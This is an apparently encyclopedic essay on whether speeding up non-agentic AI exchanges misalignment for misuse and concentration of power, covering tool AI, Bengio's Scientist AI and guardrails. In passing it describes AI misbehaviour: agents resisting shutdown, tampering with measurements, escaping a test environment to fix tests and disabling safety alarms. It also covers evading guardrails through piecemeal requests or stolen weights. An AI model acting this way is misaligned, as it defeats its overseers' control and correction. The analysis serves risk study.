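# Misuse and Concentration of Power as Risks of Speeding Up Non-Agentic AI

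## What it means to aim for a non-agentic AGI first

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across nearly all cognitive work. Many of the companies and researchers working towards it have in mind an agentic system, which receives a goal, makes a plan and carries it out. A non-agentic AGI would be just as broadly capable, but would only answer questions, make predictions or produce designs when asked. Supporters of building it before agentic AGI hope that people could gain most of the benefits of advanced AI while avoiding systems that pursue goals nobody intended. The idea is more than a decade old, and its supporters still disagree about whether it mainly means building non-agentic AI or forbidding agentic AI.

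### Tools, agents and predictors

An AI system is a tool if it answers, predicts, classifies or designs on request and pursues no goals of its own in the world. For example, a chemist who wants a better catalyst might ask a language model, which returns a ranked list of candidates with an estimated yield for each and does nothing further. The chemist then rejects a candidate that looks unsafe and runs the experiment by hand.

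Suppose an engineer then connects the same model to a robotic laboratory and a purchasing account, and instructs it to raise the yield above 90 per cent. The system picks a reaction, orders the reagents, runs the reaction, reads the measurement and starts again, for weeks, without anyone approving each step. The system is now an agent, meaning an AI system that plans and takes actions over many steps to reach a goal, even though the model hasn't changed. The words "tool" and "agent" therefore describe a whole system, including its software, permissions and instructions, and inspecting the model alone may not be enough to tell which word applies.

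A predictor is a tool that developers have trained only to estimate what is true or likely, and people call it an oracle when they use it to answer questions. Many chatbots are not predictors in this strict sense. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) explains why by dividing agency into three components, each a matter of degree. Affordances are the actions open to a system. Goal-directedness is a preference for one outcome over another, all else being equal. Intelligence is knowledge and the ability to reason with it. A chess program is goal-directed because it prefers winning to losing, while a classifier trained only to give accurate probabilities has no such preference. On this account, a language model trained only on human text has no goals either, but developers usually then add some through instruction tuning and reinforcement learning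 from human feedback, which push the model towards responses that people rate highly.

Misalignment and misuse are separate risks in the laboratory. Misalignment occurs when an AI system pursues goals that its developers and users did not intend. For example, the automated laboratory might raise the recorded yield by interfering with the measuring instrument, because its instruction specified only the number. Misuse occurs when people deliberately use an AI system to do serious harm or seize power. A chemist could misuse the question-answering version by asking it how to make a poison gas, even though the system has no goal of its own and answers correctly.

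### The strategy in four steps

The case for a non-agentic AGI first runs as follows:

1. The worst misalignment risks come from AI systems that pursue goals.
2. A system can be very capable without pursuing any.
3. Whichever type of AGI arrives first will shape what people build afterwards.
4. Developers should therefore speed up the non-agentic type, so that it arrives first.

Different authors defend different steps, and the steps are not equally strong.

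Having goals can make an AI dangerous because some goals, such as staying switched on, help with almost any other goal. Safety researchers call these instrumental goals. A laboratory agent cannot reach its target yield if someone shuts it down, so a capable enough agent has a reason to prevent shutdown even though no one asked it to. Bengio and colleagues argue that the dangerous cases require affordances, goal-directedness and intelligence together, and that removing any one would deal with most categories of loss-of-control risk.

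Whether an AI can be highly capable without having goals is more contested. Karnofsky (2012), in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, pointed to Google Maps, which plans routes far better than a person does and has no reason to trick anyone into taking them. *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*, a discussion post that reproduces this part of the essay, also includes an objection from Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Singularity Institute. He held that an AI needs goals to decide how to think, because it has to choose what to learn and pick good answers from a vast number of bad ones. A participant in an online reading group, *Superintelligence 16* (2014), suggested that map software does have a kind of goal, putting the right pixels on the screen, but that this goal involves almost nothing else in the world. On that view, developers need to avoid goals about the state of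 the world, and a system can search very hard for a good answer without having one. But it is hard to be sure that training has produced only the harmless kind of goal. For instance, an oracle trained to maximise its long-term accuracy could score better by making the world more predictable.

The value of building a non-agentic AGI first depends on what people would do with the head start. Karnofsky expected that a tool AGI could help researchers so much in working out how to make agents safe that their earlier work on the problem would be moot. But the head start might be short. *Superintelligence 15*, a summary of part of Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, includes Bostrom's point that anyone able to make a good oracle could probably make a generally capable AI too.

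The other three steps alone do not justify speeding tools up. Differential development means changing the order in which technologies arrive by speeding some up relative to others, and slowing agents down could also make tools arrive first. Speeding tools up also works only if progress on tools does not directly become progress on agents, and the engineer in the example needed only connecting software. If tools arrive sooner, so does any harm people can do with them, which is why the research organisation Forethought and others have taken an interest in the order of AI's effects.

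### From tool AI to language models

According to *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, Karnofsky introduced the idea of "tool AI" in a 2011 written discussion with the investor Jaan Tallinn. Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, set it out more fully in the 2012 essay, which explained why GiveWell would not recommend the Singularity Institute. That charity wanted to give a future superintelligent agent "Friendly" goals. Karnofsky thought the project extremely dangerous even if its theory looked sound, because everything would depend on a theory that no one had tested.

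Karnofsky distinguished an agent from a tool by their instructions. Both first calculate which action A would maximise some quantity P, given a fixed set of data D. For a chemist, P might be the yield of a reaction and A the choice of catalyst. An agent then carries out A, while a tool shows the user A, its likely consequences and the other options that scored well. Karnofsky observed that programmers can separate calculating an action from carrying it out in nearly all existing software. He expected the same to hold for AGI, though without great confidence.

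Some of the objections Karnofsky answered in the first prominent argument for tools are still current. One is that a tool might need to gather data, which is a kind of action. Karnofsky replied that it can treat its data as fixed and recommend what people should collect next. Another is that people might build agents anyway to outrun their rivals. Karnofsky accepted that this could happen and concluded that security measures were needed to stop people launching unsafe agents.

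*Thinking inside the box*, by Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, examined a related idea, the oracle AI, which it defined as one that does not act in the world except by answering questions. It found that even this narrow approach presents considerable challenges. Karnofsky complained that such work pictured an agent locked in a box, with goals that its keepers had to contain. Bostrom's 2014 book distinguished oracles from "genies", which carry out commands, and "sovereigns", which act on their own. It noted that an oracle might be a mere tool or a rational agent whose only permitted action is to answer. The two would look alike to a user, but only the agent would have a motive to slant its answers.

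In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) questioned whether AGI had to be a single system. He described comprehensive AI services, a large and growing collection of systems that each perform bounded tasks and together could do anything a general intelligence could. One service might propose reactions, another might predict toxicity and another might schedule equipment. Because AI research and development also consists of tasks, services could speed up AI progress without a self-improving agent at the centre. Agents would be one product among many. Drexler listed empowering bad actors and making dangerous agents easier to develop among the risks. In *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years*, after four years of language models, he judged that the abstract model still fitted well, although the technology had gone in a direction he had not anticipated.

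Language models gave the idea a concrete candidate. Brandes (2023), in *Language Models are a Potentially Safe Path to Human-Level AGI*, gave three reasons for thinking them safer than systems trained by open-ended reinforcement learning:

- They work in text that people can read, so people can monitor them.
- They learn to predict what humans write, so training puts less pressure on them to exceed human ability. Brandes compared programs that imitate human games of Go with AlphaZero, which learned by playing to win and for which the human level meant nothing.
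- They are predictors, so training puts less pressure on them to become agents.

Brandes supported the point about agency by comparing two imaginary models. Both give satisfactory answers, but the second can also plant text that lets its future self carry out a plan no human would understand. The objective of predicting text does not favour the second model, so Brandes saw no reason why training would produce it.

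The policy Brandes drew from this allowed for more agency than the argument suggests. Brandes preferred chaining calls to existing models, with each output becoming the next input, to training larger models. Brandes accepted that such chains could act as agents and relied on the written record of their reasoning to expose dangerous plans. Brandes also warned against training models to plan ahead or rewarding them for long-term consequences, and said the approach still carried significant dangers.

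These claims are now out of date. Brandes was writing about GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of early 2023, and about early experiments in chaining such as Auto-GPT. Developers have since trained language models heavily with reinforcement learning, and the best of them exceed human experts at some tasks, so an argument based on models that merely imitate people no longer applies to the leading systems. According to a later note on the essay's page, the essay was somewhat incorrect about agency, because the models did not develop it by themselves and people deliberately built structures around them to provide it. The comparison of the two imaginary models may well have been right about pure prediction, but it had no bearing on what companies would choose to build.

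### Scientist AI

By May 2023, Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal and a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI, was arguing for tool AI and a ban on "executive" AI, according to the index of posts in LessWrong's *Tool AI*. The 2025 paper by Bengio and colleagues turns that position into a research plan for Scientist AI, a system that would try to understand the world without having preferences about how it should be.

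The design has two components. The first is a world model, which generates theories that could explain a body of observations and gives each theory a probability by Bayes' rule:

P(theory | data) ∝ P(theory) × P(data | theory)

The term P(theory) is larger for shorter theories, and P(data | theory) is larger for theories that predict the observations well. The second component, the inference machine, answers questions. It takes a question X and a possible answer Y and returns the probability of Y, averaged over the theories according to their weight:

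P(Y | X, data) = Σ P(Y | X, theory) × P(theory | data)

Suppose three theories of how a catalyst works have weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and give the catalyst a 90, 50 and 10 per cent chance of success respectively. Averaging the three estimates by weight gives 0.45 + 0.15 + 0.02, or 62 per cent. A system that used only the leading theory would answer 90 per cent. Bengio and colleagues regard this caution as a safety feature, because confident errors do the most damage when the stakes are high. Exact averaging is impossible for realistic problems, so a neural network would learn to approximate it from examples that the world model generates.

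The system also treats a sentence in its data as evidence that someone wrote it, and assigns a separate probability to whether it is true. An author might claim in print that the catalyst works because it does, or because they have something to sell. A model that only imitates text has no clear way to distinguish these cases.

The design differs most from an agent in its training. In reinforcement learning, a system tries actions and training strengthens whatever raised its reward, so the system can learn to change the world to score better. Bengio and colleagues would fix the Scientist AI's training objective in advance and train it on a fixed dataset. Training would change only the network's internal parameters, and no part of its score would depend on what happens after someone reads an answer. The system would keep no memory between questions. Users could also ask for predictions about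 an imagined world in which no one ever sees the output, so that a prediction could not make itself come true.

People would still run the experiments in scientific work. The Scientist AI would suggest those likely to best distinguish between competing theories, a researcher would perform one, and the result would be added to the data for the next round. Bengio and colleagues also want to use the system as a guardrail, a separate check that blocks requests, answers or actions judged too dangerous. It would estimate the probability that another AI's proposed action causes harm, and block the action if that probability exceeded a set threshold.

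The design offers more assurance the closer a real network comes to the ideal. The equations give one correct answer to each well-posed question, which leaves no room to choose among answers to serve a hidden agenda, but a network reaches that answer only in the limit of unlimited computing power. With finite resources it may miss good theories. Bengio and colleagues also concede that requests for plans of action could bring back some of the risks of agents, even without any reward. They describe the design as a protection against accidental loss of control and say that preventing misuse needs further measures. In the 2025 paper, Scientist AI is a plan and not a working system, though LawZero, the non-profit organisation Bengio founded to pursue this work, published a safety case in 2026.

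### Speeding up, substituting and forbidding

Brandes, Bengio and Aguirre ask for different things, though people often describe them as holding one position. Brandes wanted safety advocates to support, "or at least not oppose", progress through chained language models, which comes closest of the three to asking for acceleration. Bengio and colleagues want researchers and governments to move effort from agents to a safer design. They expect this design to speed up science, but they base their proposal on the precautionary principle and do not call for faster AI progress in general.

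In *Keep the Future Human*, Anthony Aguirre (2025) of the Future of Life Institute defines AGI as the combination of high autonomy, generality and intelligence, at levels that match or exceed the best humans. By that definition, a non-agentic AGI is a contradiction in terms, and a system others would call one counts as a powerful tool. Aguirre wants to prohibit systems that combine all three properties. To keep them from being built, he proposes caps on the computing power used to train and run AI, strict legal liability for systems with all three properties, and regulation that tightens with risk.

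In the chapter *Engineering the future*, Aguirre defines tool AI as any AI that lacks that combination and that people can reliably control. This is broader than the ordinary sense of "tool" because it includes some agents. A robotic laboratory that acts by itself but can work only on one family of reactions would qualify, as would a very knowledgeable oracle that never acts. A system able to run any laboratory and do most other things would not. Aguirre also requires that people stay closely involved and keep the key decisions, and that any autonomous part come with a guarantee, meaning a numerical probability of failure and a reason to believe it. The policy is hard to read as a plan for acceleration, since Aguirre accepts that it would slow medical progress, and its computing caps would limit large tools as well as agents.

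In August 2025 the Foresight Institute, a non-profit that studies emerging technologies, published a scenario of such a future, running to 2035. In this Tool AI pathway, powerful, controllable systems with limited agency deliver many of the benefits that people associate with AGI. The institute offers the scenario as a starting point for criticism, not as a prediction or an endorsement. Nearly every expert interviewed for the project preferred a future of this kind, at least for the near term. In the comments on the announcement, a reader contrasted this with a survey on the Effective Altruism Forum in which one of 39 respondents had voted to ban AI agents. A reply from the project suggested that the experts mostly saw Tool AI as an interim state that keeps the option of AGI open until society is better prepared, and that they might have answered differently about a permanent arrangement.

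Very few writers in this literature advocate outright acceleration of non-agentic AI. Karnofsky called for more attention to the distinction between tools and agents, and Drexler described where AI development seemed to be heading. Brandes came closest to advocating acceleration, but had many reservations and was writing about a technology that has since changed.

### The frontier in late 2026

The leading laboratories build agents. Bengio and colleagues described agents as the companies' growing focus in February 2025, and a month later Aguirre reported that companies had informally named 2025 the "year of the agent". Agents are commercially attractive because, as *Agency in Humans and AI* (2026) points out, users often cannot specify every step of a task in advance, and nobody would take a driverless taxi that needed instructions for each turn. People can give an agent a goal and let it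 work out the steps, but they give up some control by doing so.

Building a non-agentic AGI first would now require a change of course, which has become harder over time. In 2012, Karnofsky could call the tool the default picture of how AGI would work, because nearly all software worked that way. Now a non-agentic design would have to overtake agents, which already have most of the money and talent behind them, or governments would have to hold agents back. Several research groups are working on non-agentic systems, but a chemist who wants answers today will most likely get them from a model that its developer also sells as an agent.

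## Whether avoiding agents exchanges misalignment for misuse

The main objection to bringing tools forward is that it would reduce one danger by increasing another. Set out in full, the argument has four premises:

1. A tool has no harmful goals of its own.
2. A tool serves whoever holds it.
3. Some holders want to harm or dominate other people.
4. Speeding tools up puts them in those people's hands before safeguards are ready.

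If all four premises hold, speeding up tools lowers the risk of misalignment and raises the risk of misuse. The argument is awkward for supporters of tools because its first premise is their own. An opponent can grant that a highly capable AI without goals is possible and still object that it would do anything for anyone.

The claim that some holders would have bad intentions needs little defence. In *Misalignment or misuse?*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) consider it close to certain for any AI with many users, and note that governments are among those already trying to misuse current models. Whether safeguards would come too late depends on the danger and on how quickly people can build defences against it. It is more open to dispute whether a tool lacks harmful goals, whether it serves any holder, and whether avoiding agents would exchange misalignment for misuse.

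### Whether a capable AI can lack harmful goals

The most detailed case that AI can be built without agency comes from LawZero, Bengio's non-profit. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) examines the predictor central to Scientist AI and aims to remove implicit agency, meaning goal-directed behaviour that no designer specified. A model could acquire implicit agency by imitating people, who have drives of their own, or through training that rewards answers for their effect on the people rating them.

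The proposed remedy is consequence invariance: training never selects a predictor based on what happens after someone uses its answers. Developers may not reward it because a chemist liked an answer or an experiment succeeded. They also may not test two versions on real users and keep the one that made fewer errors, since that version might have made fewer errors by making the world easier to predict. The predictor can still forecast consequences, including those of its own answers, but its training does not favour one consequence over another.

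The formal definition involves rearranging the future. Let σ be any rearrangement that leaves the past alone and swaps only futures that were equally probable before the data came in, such as heads and tails on a coin that no one has tossed yet. A predictor Q is consequence-invariant if, for every statement y, context x and rearrangement σ,

Q(y | x) = Q(σy | σx)

In other words, its answers do not change when equally likely futures trade places.

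Bengio and colleagues illustrate this with a value that moves one step left or right at a time, where the published forecast influences the move. Any forecast between 25 and 75 per cent comes true, so a predictor could be perfectly accurate and still steer the value. It could bring the value to +5 by forecasting a move to the right as more likely when the value was below 5 and a move to the left as more likely when it was above. Consequence invariance rules this out, because swapping left and right must also swap the forecasts, so any pull towards +5 comes with an equal pull towards −5. But it does not rule out steering towards zero, which stays the same when left and right are swapped. The protection therefore extends only as far as the problem's symmetries, and Bengio and colleagues do not analyse how many a realistic problem would have.

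The ideal Bayesian predictor meets the definition exactly. A real network would fall short of the ideal, so the main theorem concerns how often training would produce a dangerous one. Designers first name a harmful event, H. A guardrail then withholds any answer that the predictor expects to raise the log-odds of H by a set amount or more, compared with giving no answer. (The log-odds of an event with probability p are the logarithm of p / (1 − p).) A predictor counts as dangerous if using it behind the guardrail would still raise the log-odds of H too far over the whole period of use. At every step of training,

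P(dangerous) ≤ C × R

C and R are defined by sorting all possible predictors into narrow bands by how far their answers are from the ideal. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band before training. C is the largest factor by which training multiplies the share of dangerous predictors in any band. If one predictor in a trillion were dangerous and training made such predictors a thousand times more common, the chance of getting one would be at most one in a billion.

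The proof takes a few lines of algebra, so almost everything depends on the conditions:

- Dangerous predictors must be rare among those of similar accuracy.
- Training must not make them much more common. Consequence invariance removes any direct signal towards harm, but an accidental correlation could remain.
- Nobody may have engineered the prior probabilities or the data to produce a harmful result.
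- Explicit, audited rules must govern every choice made outside the predictor, such as which answers to release.
- Even the ideal predictor, behind its guardrail, must keep the total added risk within the limit.

Bengio and colleagues expect dangerous predictors to be rare because serious harm would take many coordinated errors. In their example, a predictor screens a mental-health chatbot's replies. Gravely harming 100 users might require it to approve 100 harmful replies to each, or 10,000 errors in the same direction. If each error had a 1 in 100 chance and all were independent, the chance of making all of them would be 10 to the power of −20,000. Errors in a neural network are rarely independent, since a single flaw can affect thousands of answers, but Bengio and colleagues offer the figure only as an illustration, and the theorem does not assume independence. Nobody can calculate C or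 R for a real system. A search could refute the claim that dangerous predictors are rare by finding many of them, but it could not confirm the claim, even if it found none.

Bengio and colleagues' safety case doesn't cover people who intentionally use an honest predictor to do harm, or agents that people build on top of it. The announcement, LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), repeats both exclusions. It also presents, as a striking result, that accuracy and safety reinforce each other, because the honesty that makes the predictor useful makes coordinated deception unlikely. But accuracy increases the risk of misuse, since a more accurate predictor is more useful to someone planning an attack. The method could screen for some kinds of misuse, and one of the harmful events that Bengio and colleagues suggest is a concentration of resources in a single actor, who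 may be a third party. This works only if the people running the system choose to specify that event and leave the guardrail on.

Other critics doubt that developers can build an AI that is only a tool. *Aren’t AIs just tools?*, a web page accompanying Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that AIs tend to behave more like agents as developers train them to be more effective. It cites OpenAI's o1, which got out of its test environment to fix broken tests. OpenAI had trained o1 with reinforcement learning to solve problems, the kind of training LawZero's design forbids, so the example does not show that a predictor trained on fixed data would behave the same way. But it is a reason not to call a chatbot a tool merely because its developer has limited it to answering questions.

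The premise that a tool has no harmful goals is therefore plausible for a design that nobody has yet built at full scale, but less plausible for most systems that people now call tools.

### How people turn tools into agents

Even a predictor with no goals can become part of an agent, as the model in the automated laboratory did. Present agents, as *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) describes them, consist of a fixed language model joined to a computer by software called a harness. With a predictor in place of the language model, the harness could work like this:

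1. List some actions that might help to reach a goal.
2. Ask the predictor how likely each action is to lead to the goal, given everything that has happened so far.
3. Carry out the action with the highest probability.
4. Add the result to the record and start again.

The harness picks the action a that maximises Q(goal reached | record so far, do a). Each answer is an honest estimate, and the predictor has no memory or preference among outcomes, but the loop as a whole has both a memory and a goal. Suppose the goal is a chemical yield above 90 per cent and a safety alarm would stop the run. If disabling the alarm makes success more likely, an accurate predictor will assign success a higher probability given that action, and the harness will choose it unless some other rule forbids it. The loop can therefore pursue the instrumental goals that make agents dangerous even when all the predictor's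 answers are correct.

LawZero's own plans include a similar setup with an added check. *AI Safety* (2026) describes a version of Scientist AI in which an outside program receives the goal, makes the plan and proposes actions, such as installing a software patch, while the predictor estimates what each action would cause. This is safer than the bare loop because the predictor estimates the harm from each action before it is taken, but the person who sets up the program decides whether to include that step.

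Many people would have reasons to build the loop. Gwern Branwen's essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* gives an economic reason based on Amdahl's law, which describes how speeding up one part of a process can only speed up the whole by a limited amount. If a person's checks take up half the time of each trading decision, even an infinitely fast AI can only double the speed of trading. The better the AI becomes, the more its owner gains by removing the person. The person may also stop improving the results. In chess contests between teams that each paired humans with computers, people at first improved on the computer's play by choosing among its suggestions. From about 2007, teams increasingly won because the opposing human made a mistake, such as a slip of the mouse.

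Gwern also argues that agents should be more intelligent, because an agent can match a tool by choosing not to act and can do better by deciding which data to collect or how long to spend on a problem. This argument shows that the best possible agent is at least as capable as the best possible tool, provided that it has enough data to learn when acting helps, but not that a company could train the agent as cheaply or trust it as much. Bengio disputes the capability gap. In April 2026 he told the podcast host Robert Wiblin that Scientist AI might reason better than current models, because a system that recovers causes should cope better with unfamiliar situations. Wiblin was sceptical, arguing that companies would already be investing in the method if that were so. Bengio replied that he had not yet published the mathematics and that fierce competition kept companies to small changes in their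 existing methods.

Tools might not be able to compete with agents even if they are equally intelligent. In a comment on the interview, a reader compared two armies with superintelligent AI. One army's system tells soldiers where to aim, while the other's aims and fires by itself. The second army has an advantage even if both systems know the same things. The comparison is strongest where seconds matter, as in combat or trading. It is weaker in drug development, where a trial may take years and a few hours of human review add little delay.

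Competition is also a problem for developers who want to use predictors carefully. Training a leading model is very expensive, so rivals have good reason to copy a method that has already worked, but asking the finished model a different question costs almost nothing. The technology therefore spreads much more easily than the first developer's caution, and one reckless user may be enough to cause a disaster. One reader of the interview hoped that a slightly superhuman Scientist AI could warn developers that their plan for controlling a superintelligence would probably fail. Another answered that many people would never ask about this and would simply request instructions for building the superintelligence.

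Bengio no longer presents the lack of agency as permanent. He told Wiblin that the next step after the guardrail is an agent with the same kind of safety guarantees. The predictor would estimate how likely an action is to achieve both the user's goal and a safety goal, and designers would build a way to choose actions from those estimates. This would need modified training. The July paper does not prove that it would be safe, and LawZero describes agentic versions as current research. If the approach succeeds, people could have agents without hidden goals, which would remove one reason to fear the conversion of tools into agents. The risk of misuse would remain, because those agents would still follow their users' instructions.

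One reply to the conversion objection is that it isn't specific to tool AIs. *Unfortunately, I think that tool AIs want to become agents* argues that anyone with an aligned AGI could probably use the same methods to build a misaligned agent, whether or not the AGI contained tools. This is a fair defence of research on tools, but a weaker defence of speeding them up, because acceleration gives more people the parts for an agent sooner.

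*LLMs as a planning overhang* reaches almost the opposite conclusion, that perhaps researchers should speed up agents and slow down tools that plan. If people are going to build agents anyway, better planning tools will make those agents more powerful when they arrive. This worry is weaker while developers connect new models to agent software almost at once, because little unused planning ability builds up. But much more would build up if a government held back agents for years while encouraging tools. Developing tools first is therefore safest if restrictions on agents last, but it could be worse than having no restrictions if they suddenly fail.

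Because predictors can be converted into agents, a policy of building tools first could also leave people with both misuse and misalignment. If someone builds an agent from a predictor and tells it to disrupt a rival's computers, that is misuse. If the agent then spreads to hospitals its maker never meant to affect, that is also misalignment, even though the predictor inside it still has no goals.

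### Whether a tool serves whoever holds it

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung pose a dilemma about AGI. If an AGI is misaligned, it may take control from humanity, because power helps with almost any goal. If it is aligned, it pursues the goals of the people in charge of it, who may use it to dominate everyone else. They take the second half of this dilemma from the philosopher Simon Friederich, who argued in 2023 that a completely aligned AGI, by definition, tries to do whatever its operators want. Friederich concluded that people with a near-monopoly on such an AGI might have far more power than any present technology provides. He proposed symbiosis instead, in which AGI would exist alongside society without being aligned to particular operators.

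Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung conclude that the degree to which alignment and misuse trade off depends on the methods people use, so they do not think the definition settles the matter. Alignment is always alignment with somebody. An AGI aligned with a dictator would endanger everyone else, but one aligned with all beings whose interests matter morally would exclude no one. Alignment can also be partial, or static, so that the AGI keeps serving its operator's earlier goals. An operator whose goals change would find such a system hard to use for a long campaign.

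Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung's evidence on current methods is more worrying. Training a model to be helpful and honest makes it more useful to someone seeking dangerous information. Training it to be harmless makes it less useful to them, but a small amount of further training can undo that. Designers can also redirect a model by altering its internal representations, whether for their own purposes or because a government forces them to. Without such techniques, they argue, catastrophic misuse would be very hard, because nobody could get the system to carry out a plan reliably.

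The argument assumes an AGI that pursues goals and can act, at least indirectly, in the physical world, so not every step applies to tools. The claim that great intelligence gives its holder great power applies only partly, because a predictor can supply designs, forecasts and classifications, but people or other machines have to act on them. Someone with an agent can delegate that work to it too. This difference matters most for a small group trying to seize a country, which might need many willing helpers if it had only a tool.

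The claim that the system does what its holder wants applies more directly to tools than to agents. An agent aligned with one person might refuse to work for another, but a predictor answers the question it receives, and an accurate answer is equally useful to anyone who understands it. Because the predictor does not need to be aligned with the user's goals, the possibility of aligning it with everyone's interests does not protect against misuse either. A developer can limit who may ask questions, but the predictor itself would still answer anyone who gained access.

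Their point about alignment methods applies differently to a predictor like LawZero's. A conventional language model becomes more useful to wrongdoers as developers teach it to follow instructions. Such a predictor becomes useful to them through the same training that makes it accurate, so developers have no separate stage of instruction training to leave out.

A system without values also has no reason of its own to refuse. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung suggest that an agentic AGI with a stable goal of resisting misuse would usually succeed, because it would be more capable than the people trying to misuse it. A non-agentic AGI could not intentionally resist. They infer in a footnote that agency creates its own trade-off, since less agency lowers the risk of misalignment but raises the risk of misuse. This is very close to the exchange argument.

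Agents may not provide this protection against misuse, though. Companies sell assistants that do what customers ask, and safety researchers often want AI to be corrigible, meaning that people can correct its goals. A corrigible agent would also accept correction from a thief or a dictator. An agent that reliably resisted misuse would have to keep its goals even when its owners tried to change them, which would make it very dangerous if those goals were wrong. Society therefore cannot get this protection without accepting some risk of misalignment.

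Current models refuse many requests, but users find ways around this, and Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung note that today's agents are especially vulnerable because they offer attackers more points of entry. Guardrails can block an ordinary user's request even if the system has no values, so a tool need not be worse than an agent at preventing such misuse. The difference matters most when the owner misuses the system, because an owner can switch off guardrails, whereas an agent with firm values might still refuse. Nobody has shown that developers can build such an agent and be confident that its values are good.

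### What "exchange" could mean

The argument's conclusion conflates three claims: that misuse would become a larger share of the total risk, that it would rise in absolute terms, and that it would come sooner. Hypothetical figures help separate the first two. Suppose that building agents first carries a 10 per cent chance of a misalignment catastrophe and a 5 per cent chance of a misuse catastrophe, and that the two cannot both happen.

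| Scenario | Misalignment | Misuse | Total | Misuse as a share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents first | 10% | 5% | 15% | 33% |
| Tools first, misuse unchanged | 3% | 5% | 8% | 63% |
| Tools first, misuse somewhat higher | 3% | 8% | 11% | 73% |
| Tools first, misuse much higher | 3% | 14% | 17% | 82% |

Misuse becomes a larger share of the risk in every version of the tools-first approach, even when nobody is more likely to misuse anything, because the risk from misalignment falls faster than the risk from misuse. This is a reason to put more of the remaining effort into preventing misuse, but it is not an objection to tools. Bengio's worry that people may now be the greater threat partly reflects this shift, since he told Wiblin that he had become more hopeful about avoiding loss of control.

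A rise in absolute terms is a real cost, though not always a decisive one. In the third row misuse rises from 5 to 8 per cent and the world is still safer overall. Write M for the risk of misalignment and U for the risk of misuse. If the two catastrophes are equally bad, tools first is worse only when

U(tools first) − U(agents first) > M(agents first) − M(tools first)

Agents can be misused too, so comparing a world with tools to a world without advanced AI overestimates the left side. A criminal can delegate work to an agent that they would have to do themselves with a tool, and Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung observe that, among less capable systems, agency makes individual cases of misuse more severe. The right comparison counts both the misuse that agents would have enabled if they had come first and any misuse of agents that arrive later in the world where tools come first.

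Agents are already on sale in late 2026, so this comparison is no longer entirely hypothetical. Misuse risk should be measured by uplift, which is how much better someone does at a harmful task with the AI than with the other resources available, now including capable agents. A new tool that plans cyberattacks no better than an existing agent would add little risk of cyberattacks. The added risk would be much greater if the tool could design a new weapon that no agent could design.

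Faster work on tools could also bring misuse sooner without making it more likely in any given year. This raises the total risk only if defences do not arrive correspondingly sooner. Suppose agents would have provided a dangerous capability in 2030, faster work on tools provides it in 2028, and adequate defences arrive in 2031 either way. The period without adequate defences against the capability then grows from one year to three. If the tools also bring the defences forward to 2029, that period remains one year.

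Speeding up tools and slowing down agents both put tools first, but only speeding up tools makes them arrive earlier. The premise about unready safeguards therefore does not apply to slowing agents down, and the exchange argument has much less force against a plan like Aguirre's than against acceleration. Some policies would reduce both risks. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung suggest that less competitive racing, outside risk assessments and checks on customers' identities would help against misuse without making misalignment worse.

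### A predictor asked for a plan

Suppose a factory owner asks a predictor for the best way to double production within a year. *Tools want to become agents* points out that the best plan should use all the owner's resources, and that the AI itself may be the most powerful of them. An accurate predictor could therefore recommend connecting it to the factory and letting it act. It needs no hidden goal to do so, because the recommendation follows from the question. If the owner agrees and then loses control of the new agent, the result is an accident, even though the predictor answered correctly.

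If the owner had asked for a plan to bankrupt a rival by sabotage, following it would be misuse, even though the predictor would be doing the same kind of work as it does for the factory plan. A guardrail might block the sabotage request because the request states the harm, but the factory plan looks harmless until someone asks what the connected system would do next.

Harmful plans are harder to screen when someone asks for them in small pieces. Suppose a guardrail blocks any answer that raises the log-odds of a disaster by 0.1 or more, and someone obtains 100 answers that each raise them by 0.05. Every answer passes, but if their effects add up, the log-odds rise by 5 and the odds grow about 148-fold, so a one-in-a-million danger becomes roughly one in 7,000. Bengio and colleagues recognise this problem and suggest a fixed risk budget spread over all the answers, but leave the details to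 future work. Such a budget also requires the operator to recognise when questions from several accounts belong to one project.

### A stolen predictor

A thief who copies the model files may get the predictor without the guardrail. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung put such a thief in the same position as the model's designers, able to retrain it or change how it works. They consider theft a serious possibility, since leading models already cost about $100 million to train when they wrote, and attackers have breached even the NSA, the CIA, Google and Microsoft.

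If someone stole LawZero's predictor, it would still estimate probabilities honestly, including the probability that a particular crime would succeed. The theft would not give it a harmful goal, but its reliability, usually a benefit, would now help the thief. A misaligned agent would be much less dependable for the thief because it might deceive them or pursue its own aims, which could frustrate their plan while creating a different disaster.

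A stolen agent could still be more dangerous than a stolen predictor, because it could carry out a crime as well as advise on it. Someone who stole a predictor would need people to act on its answers, or a harness to turn it into an agent. Writing a harness is far easier than training a model, so having only a predictor may not hinder a skilled thief much. Bengio acknowledged a more extreme version of the problem in the interview, saying that someone who wanted AIs to replace humanity could remove the guardrail or tell the system to fend for itself.

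### A predictor whose owner has biased its answers

The owner of a predictor can use it to mislead people even if the predictor has no goals. Suppose a company uses a predictor to estimate the probability that its own product is unsafe. If the predictor starts from even odds, evidence that is four times as likely if the product is unsafe raises the probability to 80 per cent. If the company first sets the odds at 19 to 1 in favour of safety, the same evidence gives odds of 4 to 19 that the product is unsafe, or about 17 per cent. The predictor applies Bayes' rule correctly both times. The company could get a similar result by leaving unfavourable test reports out of the data.

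LawZero's theorem would not reveal that an owner had distorted the predictor's prior or data, because it measures danger by the probabilities that an ideal predictor would give with that same prior and data. Bengio and colleagues therefore list a neutral prior and dataset among their conditions. They think it would be difficult to select data to produce a particular harmful effect, and very unlikely to happen by accident, but they do not analyze deliberate attempts. An owner could also do something simpler and change the answers after the predictor has produced them.

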